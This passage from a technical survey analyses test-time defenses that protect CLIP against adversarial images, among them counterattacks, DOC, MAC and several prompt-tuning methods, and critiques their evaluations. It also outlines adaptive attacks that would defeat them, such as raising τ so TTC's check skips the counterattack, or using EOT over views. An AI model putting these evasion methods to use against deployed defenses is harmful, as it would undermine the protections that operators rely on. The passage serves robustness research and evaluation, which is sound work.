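This τ is unrelated to the temperature in CLIP's softmax. If the embedding has a length of 10 and the noise moves it by 1.5, τ is 0.15. TTC counterattacks if τ is below the threshold of 0.2. Otherwise, it stops and CLIP classifies the image with the random noise still on it.

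A low value counts as suspicious because Xing and colleagues found that noise of 1/255 or 4/255 moves the embeddings of attacked images unusually little, which they call "false stability". Under stronger noise, the embeddings of attacked images move disproportionately far, while those of clean images respond more steadily. They tested this on 100 random images from each dataset, attacked with PGD. The paper that introduced Hedge Defense had instead reported that attacked images are more sensitive to small noise than clean ones.

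The threshold determines how much clean accuracy TTC gives up for robustness. These are averages over the 16 datasets in percent, with two counterattack steps and PGD at 1/255:

| Threshold | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61.63 | 4.56 |
| 0.10 | 61.46 | 18.14 |
| 0.15 | 61.00 | 31.84 |
| 0.20 (default) | 59.75 | 39.17 |
| 0.25 | 57.31 | 42.62 |
| 0.30 | 54.18 | 43.89 |
| 0.40 | 47.75 | 44.52 |

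At 0.40, TTC probably counterattacks almost every image, and its accuracy on clean and attacked images differs by only 3 points. The counterattack itself therefore lowers clean accuracy by about 14 points, and TTC avoids most of this loss by not counterattacking clean images.

One threshold doesn't suit all datasets. Xing and colleagues describe robustness as leveling off after 0.2, which is roughly true of the average, but on CIFAR-10 it rises from 28.75% at 0.2 to 50.10% at 0.3. Many attacked CIFAR-10 images must therefore pass as clean at the default setting of 0.2. On ImageNet, TTC counterattacks more clean images by mistake because noise moves them less than those of other datasets, as Xing and colleagues explain in their supplement. They suggest setting the threshold separately for each kind of data, but a defender would then need to know in advance what images to expect.

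### Why the explanation of false stability falls short

Xing and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for false stability. For small noise, a first-order approximation of the encoder gives

f(x + n) ≈ f(x) + J(x)n

where J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix that holds the derivative of each number in the embedding with respect to each pixel value. The noise therefore moves the embedding by about ‖J(x)n‖. PGD follows the steepest increase in the loss, and its gradient passes through this Jacobian. According to the paper, the attacked image x′ thus lies along the path where the Jacobian responds most strongly. Random noise is isotropic, meaning that it favors no direction, so very little of it points along this path. A clean image has no such special direction, and the noise should move its embedding farther:

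‖J(x)n‖ > ‖J(x′)n‖

This conclusion doesn't follow. Isotropic noise has an equally small component along any given direction, whether the image is clean or attacked. What matters is how strongly the encoder responds to all directions together. If the noise in each pixel value is independent and uniform between −ε and ε, the average squared movement is

E‖J(x)n‖² = (ε²/3) · (the sum of the squares of all entries of J(x))

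The inequality therefore holds on average only if this sum is smaller at the attacked image than at the clean one. Moving an image in the direction that increases the loss fastest doesn't necessarily make the sum smaller.

A linear encoder, f(x) = Ax, is a counterexample. PGD still moves the image in the most harmful direction, and random noise still has almost no component along that direction, so the argument's assumptions hold. But the Jacobian is A everywhere, so the noise moves the clean and attacked embeddings by exactly the same distance.

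If attacked images really do react less to noise, the Jacobian must have changed between x and x′, and a first-order approximation around one image can't explain that change. The approximation also implies that noise four times as strong moves every image's embedding four times as far, but the embeddings of attacked images moved disproportionately far under strong noise. The lower τ could also come from the length of the embedding, which CLIP's classification ignores. The derivation leaves out the division by ‖f(x)‖, so an attack that lengthened the embedding would lower τ even if the noise moved it just as far.

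False stability has therefore been observed in images produced by certain attacks, but other images that fool CLIP may not have it. An attacker who knows how TTC computes τ can search for adversarial images without false stability.

### Results against an attacker who doesn't know about TTC

In the main experiments, the attacker runs ten steps of PGD on plain CLIP. TTC raises average robust accuracy from 2.70% to 39.17% at 1/255 and from 0.09% to 20.63% at 4/255. It lowers clean accuracy by 1.76 points with two steps and by 5.52 with five. The result doesn't depend on PGD's particular loss, since under the Carlini-Wagner attack at 1/255 TTC still reaches 38.17%. The averages cover very different results, as this selection from Xing and colleagues shows (all figures in percent):

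| Dataset | Plain CLIP, clean | TTC with 2 steps, clean | TTC with 2 steps, PGD at 1/255 | TTC with 5 steps, clean | TTC with 5 steps, PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.69 | 49.39 | 38.41 | 34.00 | 12.68 |
| Oxford Pets | 87.44 | 83.35 | 57.87 | 64.70 | 24.64 |
| Food101 | 83.88 | 82.18 | 57.84 | 80.00 | 17.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.12 | 81.18 | 28.75 | 81.18 | 28.51 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 42.59 | 53.24 | 12.19 | 53.24 | 13.57 |
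| PCAM | 52.02 | 52.73 | 52.85 | 52.73 | 47.39 |
| Average of all 16 | 61.51 | 59.75 | 39.17 | 55.99 | 20.63 |

At an attack size of 1/255, accuracy on attacked images is about two thirds of accuracy on clean ones. At 4/255, it is a little over a third. For many images, pushing the image away from the wrong embedding restores the right class, at least when the attack is small.

The average drop in clean accuracy is smaller than the drop on most datasets because it includes EuroSAT, where clean accuracy rises by 10.65 points. Random noise alone produces the same gain, so it doesn't come from the counterattack. On the other 15 datasets, clean accuracy falls by about 2.6 points on average. On ImageNet, it falls by 10.30 points with two steps and 25.69 with five.

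The five-step setting also assumes that the defender knows how strong the attack will be. Against a weak attack, too many steps damage the image and accuracy falls again. Xing and colleagues advise using no more than three steps if the strength is unknown, which rules out the setting that gave the 20.63%.

PCAM inflates the average gain because it has only two classes, so any change to the wrong answer produces the right one. It accounts for 3.3 points of the 36.47-point average gain at 1/255.

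When the attack budget is four times larger, robust accuracy is almost unchanged on CIFAR-10 and slightly higher on EuroSAT. A larger budget that doesn't help the attack is one of the warning signs of gradient masking. The comparison isn't strict, because the number of counterattack steps also changes, but the results are what one would expect if the attack used the extra budget to fool plain CLIP instead of the defended system.

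The attacker's objective also matters. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* tested TTC at 4/255 against three types of attack. The first targets the match between image and text, the second aims for a particular wrong class, and the third uses no labels.

| Type of attack | Accuracy with TTC under PGD | Accuracy with TTC under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Image-text match | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| Particular wrong class | 25.4% | 6.2% |
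| No labels | 10.2% | 1.6% |

On clean images, TTC scored 40.9% and plain CLIP 63.9%. The fine-tuned encoder FARE scored 48.0% on clean images and at least 45.9% under every attack. That drop is so small that the attacks were probably made against plain CLIP, without taking FARE or TTC into account. If so, TTC can fail even against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

### Random noise, Anti-adversary and Hedge Defense

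Xing and colleagues adapted older methods because no other test-time defenses for CLIP existed. These methods can all change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

| Defense | Steps | Clean | PGD at 1/255 | PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.51 | 2.70 | 0.09 |
| Random noise | 0 | 61.61 | 3.86 | 0.06 |
| Anti-adversary | 2 | 57.35 | 12.01 | 0.53 |
| Hedge Defense | 20 | 56.62 | 13.81 | 1.19 |
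| TTC | 2 | 59.75 | 39.17 | – |
| TTC | 5 | 55.99 | – | 20.63 |

Without its gradient steps, TTC only adds random noise to the image. This gains about one point against a 1/255 attack, even though the noise can be four times as large as the attack. Almost all of TTC's robustness therefore comes from the direction of the counterattack, not from just disturbing the attacker's pattern.

The CLIP version of Anti-adversary increases the image's similarity to the class prompt that already matches it best. For an attacked image, that prompt usually names a wrong class. The method still gains 9 points at 1/255, perhaps because its steps are coarse compared with the attack and sometimes move an image back across the decision boundary by accident. The gain almost disappears at 4/255.

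Hedge Defense increases the cross-entropy loss summed over all candidate classes. Its designers found that the loss surface is smoother around the correct class, so an attack on all classes at once should harm the correct one least. Their classifiers had been through adversarial training, however, and CLIP has not. The summed loss also has an awkward property. With K classes, its derivative with respect to the score of class j (the similarity divided by the temperature) is

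K · pⱼ − 1

Increasing the sum therefore raises the scores of classes with more than the average probability of 1/K, and it raises the leading class's score the most. If an attack has given a wrong class almost all of the probability in a task with 1,000 classes, the derivative is close to 999 for that class and close to −1 for the others. In terms of the scores, Hedge Defense then reinforces the wrong answer, much as Anti-adversary does. It can help only if the encoder responds to the perturbation in a way that favors the correct class anyway, and the results suggest this rarely happens with CLIP.

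Counterattacking is also slow. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* measured up to 189 milliseconds per image for Hedge Defense and about 32 for Anti-adversary, nearly as long as TTC. Averaging predictions over flips and crops came closest to TTC at 1/255, reaching 33.28%, but its results varied considerably between runs.

### Counterattacks on fine-tuned encoders

TTC can also run on an encoder that has been through adversarial fine-tuning. Here the attacker has full access to the fine-tuned encoder but again doesn't know about TTC. These are averages over 16 datasets in percent, with PGD at 1/255:

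| Encoder | Clean | Clean with TTC | Robust | Robust with TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 40.25 | 39.81 | 26.54 | 29.06 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.30 | 41.89 | 28.76 | 30.81 |
| FARE | 51.02 | 49.92 | 20.00 | 33.85 |

FARE gains 13.85 points, while the other two gain between 2 and 3. A counterattack needs an encoder that reacts to small changes in the image, and fine-tuning removes much of this sensitivity, though less in FARE. The fine-tuned encoders lose so much sensitivity that Xing and colleagues couldn't use them to compute τ. They used the original CLIP encoder instead, so this version of the defense has to keep two encoders in memory.

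Plain CLIP with TTC scores 39.17%, more than any of these combinations, but the comparison assumes an attacker who doesn't know about the counterattack. The gains from adding TTC to the fine-tuned encoders were measured under the same assumption. Against an informed attacker, adding TTC may even make a fine-tuned encoder such as FARE less robust, while plain CLIP has almost no robustness to lose. In tests by Croce and colleagues, test-time steps made four of five robust classifiers less robust once the attack took those steps into account.

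### An adaptive attack without results

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can circumvent test-time defenses, and an appendix describes one for TTC. It treats the counterattack as a function of the image,

φ(x) = x + δ*(x)

where δ*(x) is the perturbation that moves the embedding farthest. The attacker then looks for an image within the budget that maximizes the classification loss of φ(x), not of x. Since δ*(x) is itself the result of an optimization, the appendix replaces it with a single step from random noise:

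φ(x) ≈ x + δ₀ + η∇h(x, δ₀), where h(x, δ) = ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖

The gradient is with respect to δ, and η is the step size. PGD can then attack this expression.

Xing and colleagues end the appendix by saying that the attacker may break the counterattack this way, but they report no results for this attack. They repeat the description in the conference supplement, again without results. Neither version gives figures for an informed attacker to compare with the headline 39.17% and 20.63%, so such a test of TTC has to come from other researchers.

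The attack wouldn't fully unroll the defense in any case. TTC takes two or five steps, projects each result back into the budget, averages over the steps and stops early if τ is high. The approximation covers only one step and leaves out everything else. Its derivative with respect to the image is

I + η · ∂²h/∂x∂δ

and the second term disappears if the software detaches the inner gradient, as PyTorch does by default. The formula doesn't settle which version an attacker would be running.

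The appendix simplifies TTC by using the gradient itself, whereas other descriptions use only its sign. If the deployed defense uses only the sign, this simplification may help the attacker by providing a smooth substitute for it. The attacker would still need EOT, because the defense draws new noise for every image.

The approximation also misses what may be the easiest way to attack TTC, which is to keep the counterattack from starting. An attacker could add a term to the attack's loss that rewards a higher τ and look for an image that CLIP misclassifies and whose embedding moves by at least 20% of its length under noise. TTC would treat that image as clean and add only random noise, which hardly protects CLIP. In the threshold experiment, when a threshold of 0.05 let attacked images pass the check, robust accuracy was only 4.56%. It isn't known how often an attacker could meet both conditions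 within the same budget, but the explanation of false stability doesn't rule it out.

### Directional Orthogonal Counterattack (DOC)

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, start from the mismatch between the two objectives. The attacker increases the classification loss, while the counterattack increases the distance between embeddings. They argue that following the gradient of the distance alone confines the search to a narrow region, which may not contain the perturbation that would undo the attack. Their defense, DOC, adds random exploration to each step. It scales the gradient to a length of one, which gives g, and draws a random vector r. It then removes the part of r that points along g, scales what is left to a length of one and adds it to the gradient:

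d = g + λ · r⊥

Here r⊥ is the part of r at right angles to g, and λ sets how much of it to add. DOC then averages d with the directions of earlier steps (momentum) and moves each pixel value by the sign of the result. It takes four steps and has the same counter-budget as TTC.

Making the random vector perpendicular to the gradient makes little difference in practice, because with so many pixel values a random vector is already almost perpendicular to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about 1/388. DOC is therefore close to TTC with random noise added to the gradient. If λ were 1 and the entries of both the gradient and the noise followed a bell curve, the noise would reverse the sign of the first step for a quarter of the pixel values.

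DOC also replaces the threshold with a gradual one. It compares the embeddings of several noisy copies with that of the original image by cosine similarity, which ignores length, and uses the average to set the strength w of the counterattack:

w = σ(γ · (c − s))

The score s is one minus the average similarity, c is a threshold, γ controls how sharp the transition is, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The text and the formula are inconsistent about which images are suspicious. According to the text, a high score indicates an attacked image. But with a positive γ, the formula weakens the counterattack as the score rises, which makes sense only if attacked images are the stable ones, as Xing and colleagues found.

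Jiang and colleagues tested the two changes separately at 4/255. These are averages over 16 datasets in percent:

| Version | Clean | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 55.66 | 21.43 | 20.70 | 21.97 |
| With the gradual threshold | 58.23 | 23.37 | 22.27 | 22.66 |
| With the exploring steps | 55.38 | 31.83 | 29.02 | 26.07 |
| With both (DOC) | 58.27 | 31.04 | 28.15 | 25.89 |

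The exploring steps provide nearly all of the extra robustness, and the gradual threshold provides the extra clean accuracy. Clean accuracy on ImageNet still drops sharply, from 59.72% to 41.91%, though TTC lowers it to 32.36% in the same experiment.

DOC's advantage over TTC shrinks from 9.6 points under PGD to 3.9 under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is slightly less effective against TTC than ten steps of PGD, which is consistent with the fact that AutoAttack stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image.

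The main evaluation includes no attack that accounts for the counterattack. This omission matters because DOC adds randomness to every step, which would make a single gradient through the defense noisier than for TTC. An attacker would probably need EOT with many draws to measure how much of the added robustness remains.

### FPT-Noise and multi-view counterattacks

*FPT-Noise* (2025) tries to remove TTC's need for a different number of steps at each attack strength. It uses CLIP's image encoder to adapt the counterattack noise to each image and takes two steps at both 1/255 and 4/255. At 1/255, it reports losing 1.12 points of clean accuracy. The evaluation uses ten-step PGD and standard AutoAttack. The PGD results assume an attacker who has CLIP's weights and gradients but doesn't know about any test-time defense, as in TTC's main experiments.

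Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, attribute TTC's weakness against strong attacks to its anchor and its threshold. The anchor is the embedding of the image that the attacker optimized, and the threshold only decides between a full counterattack and none. Their defense, multi-view guided adaptive counterattack (MAC), makes several altered copies of the image by shifting or rotating it, changing its colors, blurring it or adding noise. It counterattacks the original and each copy, then averages their similarity scores to choose a class.

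The views have less to do with each other than the name suggests. MAC maximizes the combined movement of all embeddings, whose square is the sum

Σᵢ ‖f(vᵢ + δᵢ) − f(vᵢ)‖²

where vᵢ is a view and δᵢ its own perturbation. Each perturbation appears in only one term and has its own budget, so maximizing the sum is the same as maximizing each term separately. In effect, MAC runs TTC's search independently on every view. The views influence one another only at the end, when MAC averages their scores.

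MAC also scales each counterattack by how far another random alteration moves that view's embedding. It counterattacks more strongly when the movement is larger, the reverse of TTC's rule. On ImageNet, the average movement increased steadily with attack strength. This finding and TTC's can both be true, because whether an attacked image looks stable depends on the size of the disturbance. Blurring or rotating an image changes it far more than noise of 4/255 does, and Xing and colleagues also saw attacked images become unstable under larger disturbances.

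Kim and Um compare the two defenses on Caltech101:

| | TTC | MAC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| One step of PGD at 1/255 | 78.8% | 82.0% |
| 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 | 26.3% | 80.6% |

MAC has a large advantage under the strong attack, but the attack doesn't target MAC. Kim and Um define it as maximizing CLIP's loss on the single perturbed image, without MAC's copies, counterattacks or averaging. This may explain why MAC loses only 1.4 points between the weakest attack and one with a hundred times as many steps and four times the budget. Additional steps fit the perturbation more closely to plain CLIP's response to that one image, which doesn't necessarily make it more harmful after a rotation or a blur. An attack on MAC itself would have to maximize the loss of the averaged prediction over many random sets of copies, with the counterattacks included.

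## Can a prompt tuned to each test image make CLIP robust?

Unlike counterattacks, which change the image, prompt tuning changes the text that CLIP compares the image with. A prompt such as "a photo of a cat" enters the text encoder as a row of vectors, roughly one per word, and these vectors don't have to correspond to real words. A defender can therefore adjust the vectors for "a photo of a" by gradient descent for each incoming image, without changing CLIP's weights. Researchers first used this to improve accuracy on unusual clean images, and several groups have since turned it into a defense.

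### Ordinary test-time prompt tuning

A test image comes without a label, so the tuning needs an objective that works without one. TPT (test-time prompt tuning), the method behind most of these defenses, looks for a prompt that makes CLIP's answers confident and consistent:

1. Make randomly altered copies of the image, such as crops and flips. Together with the original, there are typically 64 views.
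2. Classify each view and compute the entropy of its class probabilities, H(p) = −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. It is 0 if one class has all the probability and highest if all classes are equally likely.
3. Keep only the views with the lowest entropy, for example the lowest 10%. This removes crops that show little more than background.
4. Average the class probabilities of the remaining views and take one gradient step on the prompt vectors to lower the entropy of this average.
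5. Classify the original image with the tuned prompt.

The average has low entropy only if the views are confident and agree with one another. Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, found that tuning the prompt to lower this entropy raised average clean accuracy on eight datasets from 53.2% to 55.2%, using CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder. Under attack, accuracy was only 3.6%.

### When the views disagree

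An attack usually makes CLIP very confident in the wrong class, so the attacked image easily passes the confidence filter in step 3. Cropping shifts and rescales the perturbation, which weakens it, so some crops may still favor the right class, though less confidently. Suppose the image shows a cat, there are only two classes, and three views pass the filter:

| View | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked image | 0.01 | 0.99 |
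| First crop | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Second crop | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.47 | 0.53 |

Two of the three views favor "cat", but the average favors "dog" because the attacked view gives "dog" a probability close to 1. Lowering the entropy of the average therefore makes "dog" even more likely. A new prompt changes the text embeddings for all views at once. If it raises the dog score by 1 relative to the cat score in every view, the average becomes 69% dog, so the tuning reinforces the attacker's answer.

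A more basic limit is that prompt tuning doesn't move the image embedding, which the attack has pushed far from where it belongs. One small update to the prompt moves the class boundaries only slightly, often too little to put the embedding back on the right side.

### R-TPT drops the agreement term

R-TPT (robust test-time prompt tuning) starts from an exact decomposition. If p̄ is the average of the class probabilities p₁, …, p_B of the B selected views, then

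H(p̄) = (1/B) Σ H(pᵦ) + (1/B) Σ KL(pᵦ ‖ p̄)

The first term is the average entropy of the single views, which Sheng and colleagues call pointwise entropy. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far each view's probabilities are from the average. In the example, the total of 0.691 splits into 0.426 and 0.265. Minimizing the second term pulls every view toward the average, which the attack has distorted, so R-TPT minimizes only the first.

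In the example, this reverses the direction of the step. Let q be a view's probability for "dog" and u its dog score minus its cat score. The derivative of the view's entropy with respect to u is

dH/du = −u · q(1 − q)

This is −0.045 for the attacked view, where q(1 − q) is tiny because the prediction is nearly certain, and +0.178 for each crop. The two crops together outweigh the attacked view by almost eight to one, so the step that lowers pointwise entropy goes toward "cat". A shift of 1 in that direction makes the average prediction 58% cat.

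Minimizing pointwise entropy strengthens whatever class the less certain views already prefer, whether or not it is correct. If both crops leaned slightly toward "dog", R-TPT would push them further that way. The method therefore depends on cropping or distortion removing the perturbation's effect.

R-TPT also classifies differently from TPT. Instead of relying on the original image, it averages the predictions of all views and gives more weight to those whose embeddings resemble others. The reliability of view i is its average cosine similarity to its K nearest neighbors among the views, and a softmax turns these values into weights:

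rᵢ = (1/K) Σ cos(fᵢ, fₖ), wᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

An attacked image tends to be an outlier among its own crops, so it should get little weight, and Sheng and colleagues report a weight close to zero. But the formula as printed can't produce such a large difference between views. Reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 would give weights that differ only by a factor of 1.5. A practical version needs to divide the reliabilities by a small temperature. *T-VSS*, a later defense that uses the same weighting, sets the temperature to 0.05, which raises the factor in this example to about 3,000.

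### Most of R-TPT's robustness comes from averaging

Sheng and colleagues compute their attacks on CLIP before any adaptation, arguing that a real attacker would have the public model but not know the defense. Their scores on Aircraft, a dataset of airplane models, appear to contain an error, because robust accuracy equals clean accuracy for every method in the main comparisons, including undefended CLIP. *T-VSS* (Jang, Seo and colleagues, 2026) lists lower values for that dataset and otherwise the same results. The table uses the averages from *T-VSS* over the eight datasets, in percent. The image encoders ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 do more computation per image than ViT-B/32.

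| Encoder | PGD | CLIP, clean | CLIP, robust | Plain average of views, clean | Plain average of views, robust | R-TPT, clean | R-TPT, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1/255, 7 steps | 53.2 | 0.4 | 50.6 | 40.4 | 53.7 | 45.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 4/255, 100 steps | 61.4 | 0.0 | 58.4 | 31.8 | 61.1 | 39.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 4/255, 100 steps | 69.1 | 0.0 | 66.6 | 42.5 | 68.4 | 49.6 |

R-TPT preserves clean accuracy well, but averaging the views without any tuning already provides most of the robustness. Sheng and colleagues tested the components separately on ResNet-50. These figures still include the faulty Aircraft scores, which raise the robust averages slightly:

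| Components | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 2.4 |
| Prompt tuning | 55.2 | 3.6 |
| Plain average | 50.6 | 41.3 |
| Plain average and prompt tuning | 53.3 | 44.3 |
| Weighted average | 51.6 | 44.3 |
| Weighted average and prompt tuning (R-TPT) | 53.7 | 45.8 |

Adding prompt tuning to the weighted average raises robust accuracy by 1.5 points and clean accuracy by 2.1 points. Its main benefit is to recover the clean accuracy that averaging loses. The row with prompt tuning alone has exactly the same scores as ordinary TPT in the main comparison, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the KL term.

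R-TPT can also run on a fine-tuned encoder. On a ViT-B/32 adversarially fine-tuned with TeCoA, it raised robust accuracy at 4/255 from 13.1% to 21.7% but lowered clean accuracy from 33.4% to 30.9%. Another comparison in the supplement reports 32.2% robust accuracy at the same budget for a TeCoA encoder with identical clean scores. The results probably differ because the first test attacked the fine-tuned encoder directly, while the second reused attacks made against plain CLIP.

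The second comparison also sets R-TPT against fine-tuning. On plain CLIP with ViT-B/32, R-TPT was less robust than the best fine-tuned models, even though the attacks did not take it into account. It scored 36.6% on adversarial images, against 40.3% for FARE and 38.9% for a TeCoA encoder with adversarially trained prompts. On clean images it was far more accurate, with 57.1% against 42.2% for FARE and 40.2% for the TeCoA model.

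### TAPT and TAME start from trained prompts

Test-time adversarial prompt tuning (*TAPT*; Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tunes prompts in both the text and image encoders. In the image encoder, the prompts are extra vectors inserted next to those that represent patches of the picture. Tuning these vectors changes the image embedding, which tuning R-TPT's text prompt can't do.

For each image, TAPT makes 64 views, keeps the most confident 10% and takes one gradient step on the sum of two losses. The first is the entropy of the averaged prediction, the quantity that R-TPT splits and partly discards. The second compares the views with stored statistics from ImageNet. At each layer l of the image encoder, TAPT computes the mean μₗ and variance σₗ² of the views' embeddings and measures their distance from a stored reference:

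D = (1/L) Σ ( ‖μₗ − μₗ,ref‖₁ + ‖σₗ² − σₗ,ref²‖₁ )

Here L is the number of layers, and the double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. TAPT gives equal weight to two references, a clean one from a prompt tuned on ordinary ImageNet images and an adversarial one from a prompt tuned on attacked images. The alignment pulls internal activations that an attack has displaced back toward values seen on ImageNet.

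TAPT is not training-free. Computing the means and variances takes one pass over ImageNet, but TAPT must first train the two prompts used to produce them. It also starts from one of these prompts, which is adversarially trained for 100 epochs on attacked, labeled ImageNet images. CLIP's own weights stay fixed and a new task needs no further training, so TAPT's results are zero-shot on other datasets, though not on ImageNet.

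TAME, by an overlapping team, replaces the single prompt with five "expert" prompts. A small network, the router, looks at the image and decides how to mix them:

P(x) = Σ πₑ(x) Pₑ, where the weights πₑ(x) add up to 1

TAME updates the five prompts and the router for each image, with additional losses that keep the router from always choosing the same expert and the experts from becoming alike. It too begins with 100 epochs of training on ImageNet, and it uses 256 views instead of 64. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, compared these defenses on ViT-B/16 at 1/255. The figures are average robust accuracies over 11 datasets in percent:

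| Method | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| One adversarially trained prompt pair, fixed | 22.7 | 17.2 |
| Mixture of expert prompts, fixed | 25.7 | 10.8 |
| R-TPT | 48.9 | 51.4 |
| TAPT | 48.1 | 53.8 |
| TAME | 51.6 | 54.1 |

R-TPT performs about as well as TAPT without training on ImageNet. TAME leads TAPT by 3.5 points under PGD, but nearly a third of that lead comes from ImageNet, where TAME scores 61.7% and TAPT 50.0%. On the other ten datasets, the lead is 2.6 points, and TAME's larger number of views may explain some of it.

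AutoAttack is much stronger than PGD against the fixed prompts but weaker against all three systems that adapt at test time. A stronger ensemble of attacks should not leave accuracy higher unless its images were made for a different target. In the stated threat model, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and perturbs the image before inference, and the defender may then respond with any defense. AutoAttack's early stopping probably makes its perturbations easier to undo than PGD's.

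TAPT resets the prompt after each image. When Wang and colleagues reset it every 32 images instead, robust accuracy rose slightly on ImageNet, from 49.92% to 51.62%, but the average on the other datasets fell from 47.85% to 44.50%. With no resets, accuracy dropped to 0.48% on ImageNet and 3.79% elsewhere. The researchers recommend resetting the prompt after every image, partly because an attacker could otherwise send images that spoil it for later users.

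### RITA matches sets of views with sets of prompts

RITA keeps a memory across images. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation*, argue that methods such as R-TPT judge each view separately and ignore how the views are distributed. RITA represents the image by 64 views and each class by four tunable prompts, helped by class descriptions from a language model. It then uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Each view holds 1/64 of the total mass, each prompt receives 1/4, and moving mass from view n to prompt m costs

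C(n, m) = 1 − cos(xₙ, zₘ)

where xₙ and zₘ are their embeddings. RITA chooses the class with the lowest total cost. One attacked view has limited influence on the result. If it is closer to the wrong class than to the right one by 0.1 in cosine similarity, the difference between the two total costs changes by only about 0.1/64, or 0.0016. Ordinary averaging of similarities limits an outlier in the same way.

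RITA also stores confident views from earlier test images under the classes it assigned to them. For a new image, it adds the cost of matching the views to these stored embeddings. This helped on both datasets where Zhu and colleagues varied its influence, but it makes predictions depend on earlier images, which TAPT avoids. An attacker who can send several images might fill the store with wrongly labeled embeddings. Their evaluation section describes all methods as classifying each image without access to other test images, which is inconsistent with storing embeddings from earlier ones.

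These percentages are averages over the eight datasets under seven-step PGD. The budget is listed as 1/255 in the tables but 4/255 in the description of the setup.

| Method | ViT-B/32, clean | ViT-B/32, robust | ViT-B/16, clean | ViT-B/16, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of views | 57.8 | 48.3 | 61.1 | 51.6 |
| R-TPT | 57.1 | 47.9 | 61.1 | 50.5 |
| RITA | 58.6 | 49.7 | 62.0 | 52.7 |

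Here R-TPT does slightly worse than a plain average, and RITA beats the average by only 1.4 and 1.1 points. The paper emphasizes a gain of 50.9 points over undefended ViT-B/16, but the clean scores it lists for that encoder match those Sheng and colleagues report for ResNet-50, so the baseline may belong to another model.

The same pattern holds for fine-tuned encoders. On FARE, RITA raises robust accuracy from 23.3% to 41.0%, R-TPT to 40.0% and plain averaging to 39.9%. Plain averaging thus achieves nearly all of the gain without tuning a prompt or storing anything.

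### T-VSS tunes the embedding instead of the prompt

Jang and colleagues argue that prompt tuning is an indirect way to repair an embedding. Their defense, T-VSS (test-time visual subspace steering), keeps R-TPT's 64 views, entropy objective and reliability weights, but moves the image embeddings directly.

It first subtracts the embedding f₀ of the incoming image from that of every other view. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions in which these differences are largest, and T-VSS keeps as many as it needs to account for 90% of their squared length. If the columns of V are these directions, T-VSS learns one shift for all views:

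f̃ᵢ = (fᵢ + Vα) / ‖fᵢ + Vα‖

T-VSS starts the coefficients α at zero and adjusts them in one optimization step to lower the weighted entropy. It then takes a weighted average of the predictions.

On ViT-B/16, an average of only 1.45 directions are left for attacked images, compared with 8.58 for clean ones. The attacked embedding probably lies so far from those of its crops that all the differences point roughly the same way, so T-VSS mostly moves the embeddings along a single line. The optimizer restricts this movement further because T-VSS takes only one AdamW step, and AdamW's first step is practically the same size for every coefficient, however large the gradient. With the learning rate of 0.1, each coefficient becomes about +0.1 or −0.1, and the gradient determines only the sign.

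The restriction to these directions matters. On ViT-B/16, the shift raises robust accuracy from 38.4% to 45.8%, while random directions of the same number leave it at 38.2%. In Jang and colleagues' main comparison, T-VSS leads on all three encoders. The following averages are for ViT-B/16, with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255 computed on plain CLIP:

| Method | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 58.9 | 4.5 |
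| Plain average of views | 58.4 | 31.8 |
| R-TPT | 61.1 | 39.9 |
| Test-time padding, which optimizes a border around the image | 61.2 | 42.9 |
| T-VSS | 60.4 | 45.8 |

T-VSS's whole lead over test-time padding comes from two datasets. It scores 54.5% on Cars, where padding scores 37.4%, and 24.4% on Aircraft, where padding scores 14.8%. Without these datasets, padding is ahead by 0.8 points. The Aircraft result is odd because T-VSS does slightly better on attacked images (24.4%) than on clean ones (24.3%). With ResNet-50, the gap is larger, at 20.3% attacked and 18.0% clean. By the usual definition, robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. Randomness in the views could explain a tenth of a point but hardly 2.3 points. Perhaps some images that T-VSS gets wrong when clean become correct after the attack, which would mean the attack barely affects the defended system on this dataset.

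T-VSS is faster than R-TPT because it encodes the views once and then works only with their embeddings. It takes 0.092 seconds per image with 16 views, while R-TPT takes 0.533 seconds with 64 views. Their robust accuracy at these settings is about the same on UCF101, a dataset of human actions.

### What an attack on these systems has to do

All of the scores above depend on the perturbation losing much of its effect when the image is altered. An attacker who knows the defense would look for a perturbation that also works on the altered copies. The simplest version of this attack draws a fresh set of views at each step, averages their predictions and changes the image to increase the loss of that average. This is EOT applied to random crops and flips. Cropping and resizing have ordinary gradients, and BPDA can approximate the gradient of any distortion that doesn't. With 64 views, each step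 takes about 64 times as much computation as a step against plain CLIP, so 100 steps require 6,400 passes through the image encoder in each direction. This is manageable for a single image but would take a lot of computation for a test set of thousands.

The attacker may not need to target the prompt tuning. In Sheng and colleagues' test of the components, the weighted average without tuning kept 44.3% and the complete defense 45.8%, so an attack that defeats the averaging has probably removed most of the protection. The tuning may even help the attacker, because once the predictions for most views favor the wrong class, minimizing entropy makes CLIP more confident in that class. The reliability weights can also help the attacker, because they give more weight to views that agree, and a perturbation that affects all views alike makes them agree.

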